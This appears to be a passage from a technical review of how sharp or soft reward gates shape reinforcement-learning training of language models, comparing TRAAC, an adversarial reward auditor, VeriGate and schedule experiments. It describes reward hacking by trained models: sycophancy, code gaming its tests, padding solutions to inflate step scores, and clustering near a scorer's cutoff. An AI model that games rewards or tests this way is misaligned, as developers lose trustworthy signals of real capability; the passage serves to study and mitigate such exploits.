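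A temperature τ set in raw units also makes the gate sharper or softer as the spread of the scores changes. A width of 50 tokens gives a soft gate when answer lengths differ by 20 tokens, but almost a step when they differ by thousands. The developer can instead scale τ with the current spread, which keeps it above its lower bound. But τ may still exceed its upper bound, because near misses don't necessarily get farther from the cutoff as the spread grows.

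### A length bonus around the median

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Think Right*, varied the width of a sigmoid directly. Their method, TRAAC, uses GRPO to train models to reason at length only on problems that need it. A correct answer earns 4 points, the right format 1, and a correct answer can earn up to 2 more for being short. The length reward, before scaling, is the larger of two numbers. One falls in a straight line from 1 for the shortest recent response to 0 for the longest. The other is a sigmoid bonus,

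1/(1 + e^((ℓ − m)/(c · m)))

where ℓ is the response's length and m the median length. The width is therefore c · m, and c = 0.1 is the standard setting. TRAAC calculates the median separately for easy, medium and hard problems, from the last ten training steps.

Singh and colleagues compared three versions on Qwen3-4B, using problems from two mathematics competitions, AIME and AMC. Lengths are in thousands of tokens:

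| Length reward | AIME accuracy | AIME length | AMC accuracy | AMC length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.64% | 9.2 | 68.19% | 7.0 |
| Straight line only | 25.30% | 6.6 | 64.09% | 4.2 |
| With sigmoid, c = 0.5 | 31.91% | 6.4 | 71.32% | 4.0 |
| With sigmoid, c = 0.1 | 45.45% | 6.7 | 79.52% | 4.2 |

They also report that a hard step at the median made training unstable in initial experiments, but give no figures. So the sweep supports a fairly sharp sigmoid over a flat one, but provides little evidence on whether a sigmoid works better than a step.

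The three trained models wrote responses of similar length on these two tests, so longer answers do not explain the better accuracy with c = 0.1. A model that Singh and colleagues trained for correctness alone, without TRAAC's compression of the reasoning, reached 44.36 percent on AIME. Setting the width to c = 0.1 therefore mostly avoided a loss of accuracy that the other two length rewards caused.

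Their explanation for the weak result at c = 0.5 is that the flatter sigmoid gives almost the same reward to responses of quite different lengths, so the signal disappears. That fits hard problems, where the median is close to the 10,000-token limit. It fits less well elsewhere, because the straight line takes over wherever it is higher than the sigmoid. Suppose recent lengths run from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens with a median of 5,000 (own calculation):

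| Length in tokens | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line only | 1 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| With sigmoid, c = 0.5 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| With sigmoid, c = 0.1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

In this example, the sigmoid with c = 0.5 changes almost nothing. With c = 0.1, it flattens the reward for short responses, so a response of 3,000 tokens gains only 0.02 by shrinking to 2,000. The benefit may therefore come partly from saturation, which removes the pressure to make short reasoning even shorter.

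Tying the gate to the median also has a drawback. The cutoff falls as responses get shorter, so the pressure to shorten them never stops. The moving clip in Fu and colleagues' comparison had the same property. A developer who wants a fixed length limit could rescale the gate's width and leave the cutoff where it is.

A second test by Singh and colleagues suggests that the hard correctness gate around the length reward matters more than the sigmoid's width. They lowered the reward for a correct answer from 4 to 1 and trained one model with the gate and one without. On AMC, the gated model scored 71.32 percent with 3,900 tokens per response, while the ungated model scored only 34.87 percent with 700.

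### A confidence score raised to a power

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, control sharpness with an exponent. They first train one model to exploit a reward model and a classifier, the auditor, to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activations. They then train the actual policy with PPO on

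R · A^γ

where A is the auditor's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the response is genuine. A higher power γ punishes doubt more severely.

Raising the power γ from zero at first reduced exploitation and improved the quality of the answers. The best power was 2 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and for excessive length, and 3 for code that games its tests. Higher powers reduced exploitation further but also suppressed genuine answers.

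The auditor's average confidence was 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits in a test set where both kinds had high rewards. Putting those averages into the formula shows why a moderate power works best (own calculation):

| Power γ | Share of reward kept at 0.89 | Share kept at 0.21 | Confidence needed to keep half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
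| 3 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.0001 | 0.89 |

At γ = 2, an average exploit has already lost 96 percent of its reward, so raising the power further takes little more from exploits but keeps reducing the reward for genuine responses. In the actual tests, at the best power, genuine responses kept 79 to 82 percent of their reward and exploits kept 5 to 7 percent.

The last column shows that changing the power also moves the effective cutoff, whereas changing the temperature does not. We therefore can't tell from the sweep whether sharper gating or a stricter cutoff produced the improvement. The results also depend on how well the auditor separates the two groups. With a weaker auditor, genuine responses would have lower confidence, and the same power would reduce their reward more.

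At the chosen powers, the method reduced sycophancy on Llama-3.1-8B from 67.6 percent under plain PPO to 36.4 percent, and test gaming from 56.9 to 18.4 percent, while the helpfulness score barely changed, from 79.2 to 78.6. These powers may not carry over to GRPO, which, unlike PPO, divides by a group's standard deviation. In a group that contains only exploits, that division would enlarge whatever small reward differences remain.

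### A sweep on probability ratios

The most explicit sharpness sweep concerns a different kind of gate. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Importance Sampling*, replace PPO's clip with a sigmoid of the probability ratio r, σ(k(r − 1)), where k corresponds to 1/τ. They trained a simulated running robot for a million steps at each setting:

| Method | PPO | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
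|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 1,630 | 1,026 | 1,959 | 1,921 | 1,756 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that moderate sharpness is best, but they tested each value of k with only one random seed. Elsewhere in the paper, they ran k = 5 with three seeds and more updates per batch, and the standard deviation was 790 in one experiment and 449 in another. The results for k = 5, 10 and 20 differ by at most 203, so only the poor result at k = 2 stands out.

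Raising k sharpens the gate, but it also gives the reward more weight against the penalty for changing the policy. This is because the sigmoid's slope at r = 1, where each update starts, is k/4, so it rises from 0.5 at k = 2 to 5 at k = 20 (own calculation). The poor result at k = 2 could therefore come from the reward's lower weight instead of the gate's shape. The sweep is also only an analogy for a reward gate, since the gate in the sweep controls the size of an update and gives no credit for near misses.

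### Starting soft and sharpening

A schedule could use a soft gate while the policy is weak and sharpen it later. The lower bound on τ supports this, because if all eight responses in the example move one unit closer to the cutoff, the smallest useful τ falls from 0.47 to 0.17 (own calculation). But the upper bound is also tightest at the start, when few honest attempts pass, so a soft gate helps most when the policy is also most likely to settle on near misses. Sharpening the gate afterwards may come too late if the policy has stopped making honest attempts.

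Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, tested schedules that mix two rewards:

w · hard + (1 − w) · continuous

The hard reward gives credit for an exactly correct answer, plus a little for the format. The continuous reward combines numerical closeness to the answer with scores for the model's confidence in its own text, signs of step-by-step reasoning, and consistency. In one schedule, w stays at 0 for 50 steps, rises linearly to 1 by step 150, and stays there until training ends at step 200. In the other, w starts at 1 and falls to 0 over the same steps.

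Sahoo trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on primary-school mathematics and tested each version on 100 problems:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hard throughout | 40% |
| Continuous to hard | 33% |
| Hard to continuous | 33% |
| Continuous throughout | 28% |

The paper's abstract says that the hybrids improved convergence speed and stability, but the results don't support that as a general claim because the continuous-to-hard schedule had the lowest stability score of the four. The results also don't establish that schedules are harmful, because with one seed and 100 problems, the gap between 40 and 33 percent is uncertain by about 13 points either way (own calculation). The continuous reward also differs from a softened correctness gate, because a response can earn much of it through fluent text. Sahoo found that the model quickly improved on easier parts of the reward, such as confidence, but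 struggled to become more accurate.

Group normalisation creates a further problem for any schedule that fades out a second reward. When every answer in a group is wrong and has the same format, the hard reward is the same for all of them, so all the differences come from the continuous reward. GRPO rescales these differences to the same size whether the continuous reward's weight is 1 or 0.01. On the hardest prompts, the continuous reward therefore stays at full strength until its weight reaches zero, then stops abruptly. Lowering the temperature of a sigmoid gate, by contrast, gradually concentrates the positive advantages on the best failures, as the earlier example with eight responses showed.

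*Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) explicitly switches between two stages, training first on dense rewards for the reasoning process and then only on whether the final answer is correct. According to the paper, this sequence makes training stable.

*Think Outside the Policy* (2025) gives no credit for near misses. One version of its method adds a bonus for correct responses that resemble expert-guided ones, and this bonus declines linearly to zero over training. Because wrong answers can't earn the bonus, it can't teach the policy to prefer near misses, but it also provides no signal when every answer is wrong.

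### A hard gate with a fallback

*VeriGate* keeps the correctness gate hard and adds a dense signal only when the gate provides none. For each problem, the model samples eight solutions. If some are right and some wrong, training uses ordinary GRPO. If all are right, there is no update. If all are wrong, a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution, supplies the advantages. The method credits each step with the sum of the scores from that step to the end, then normalises these sums across the group.

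The fallback applies often. After one epoch of ordinary GRPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model still failed every attempt on 39.9 percent of MATH, a set of competition problems, and on 78.2 percent of the harder DAPO-MATH.

The researchers trained that model on MATH and tested it on six benchmarks. The averages below are own calculations from their results:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
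| GRPO, correctness only | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, correctness only | 26.6% |
| One combined process score, always | 10.0% |
| One combined process score, only when all fail | 26.7% |
| *VeriGate*'s step-level scores, always | 21.7% |
| *VeriGate*'s step-level scores, only when all fail | 27.8% |

Restricting the process scores to groups without a correct answer made a large difference, whichever way the method used them. In the "always" rows, however, the process scores replaced correctness. A separate test added correctness to the step-level scores on every problem, with weights from 0 to 1. Raising the weight did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

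The gain over correctness alone is less certain. *VeriGate* beat GRPO by 3.0 points but beat Dr. GRPO, which also uses no process scores, by only 1.2. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain over GRPO was 1.6 points. The paper's headline improvements of about 20 and 12 percent are averages of relative gains. Most of the 12 percent comes from AIME, where accuracy rose from 6.67 to 10.00 percent, or one more problem out of 30.

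A fallback score doesn't remove the near-miss problem when most groups fail. If it favours near misses over failed honest attempts, it reinforces near misses about as much as a tiny near-miss credit does under GRPO, since that credit also matters only when no attempt in the group passes. The method therefore depends on a process score that is hard to raise without real progress.

*VeriGate*'s scores can favor longer wrong solutions over shorter ones. The paper proves that the advantages stay the same if all the summed step scores for a problem rise by the same amount or are multiplied by the same positive factor. The proof doesn't cover tricks that raise some sums more than others, such as padding a solution with extra steps. If every step scores 0.5, the average credit per step is 1.25 in a four-step solution but 2.75 in a ten-step one (own calculation).

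### What to log during training

A developer can't calculate either bound exactly in advance, but three measurements show which one is failing.

The spread of rewards within each group shows whether the gate is too sharp. An average over all groups can hide the problem, so it is more useful to log the share of groups whose rewards are all equal, both overall and among groups where no response passes. Under GRPO, it also helps to compare each group's standard deviation with the small constant that the implementation adds to it, because advantages are weakened when the standard deviation isn't much larger than the constant. Noise in the scorer also increases the spread, so a large spread doesn't prove that the gate works.

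The share of reward that goes to failing responses shows how much near-miss credit the gate gives, but under GRPO even a small share can have a large effect on training. Suppose one group has four passes that earn 1 each and four failures that earn nothing, while another consists of the eight failing responses with τ = 0.5. Failing responses then receive 1.7 percent of the total reward but 43 percent of the total positive advantage (own calculation). The share of positive advantage is therefore the better measure to monitor. If it rises while the pass rate stays flat, the policy is probably learning to earn more near-miss credit without passing.

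The distance of each score from the cutoff, in units of τ, shows where the policy is on the curve. If most responses are many units below the cutoff, the gate is acting almost like a step. If a cluster of responses stays just below the cutoff, the policy may have found a near-miss strategy. A smaller τ could help, though under GRPO a better gate score may be the only remedy. A cluster just above the cutoff can mean the policy has learned either to satisfy the requirement or to exploit the scorer.

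Only a second scorer not used in training can separate those two cases. *VeriGate* reports that when a model was trained on combined process scores alone, its solutions averaged 0.51 from the training scorer but 0.03 from a second one. Solutions from a model trained with the VeriGate method averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Both models got less than 2 percent of the answers right, which neither process score alone would have shown.
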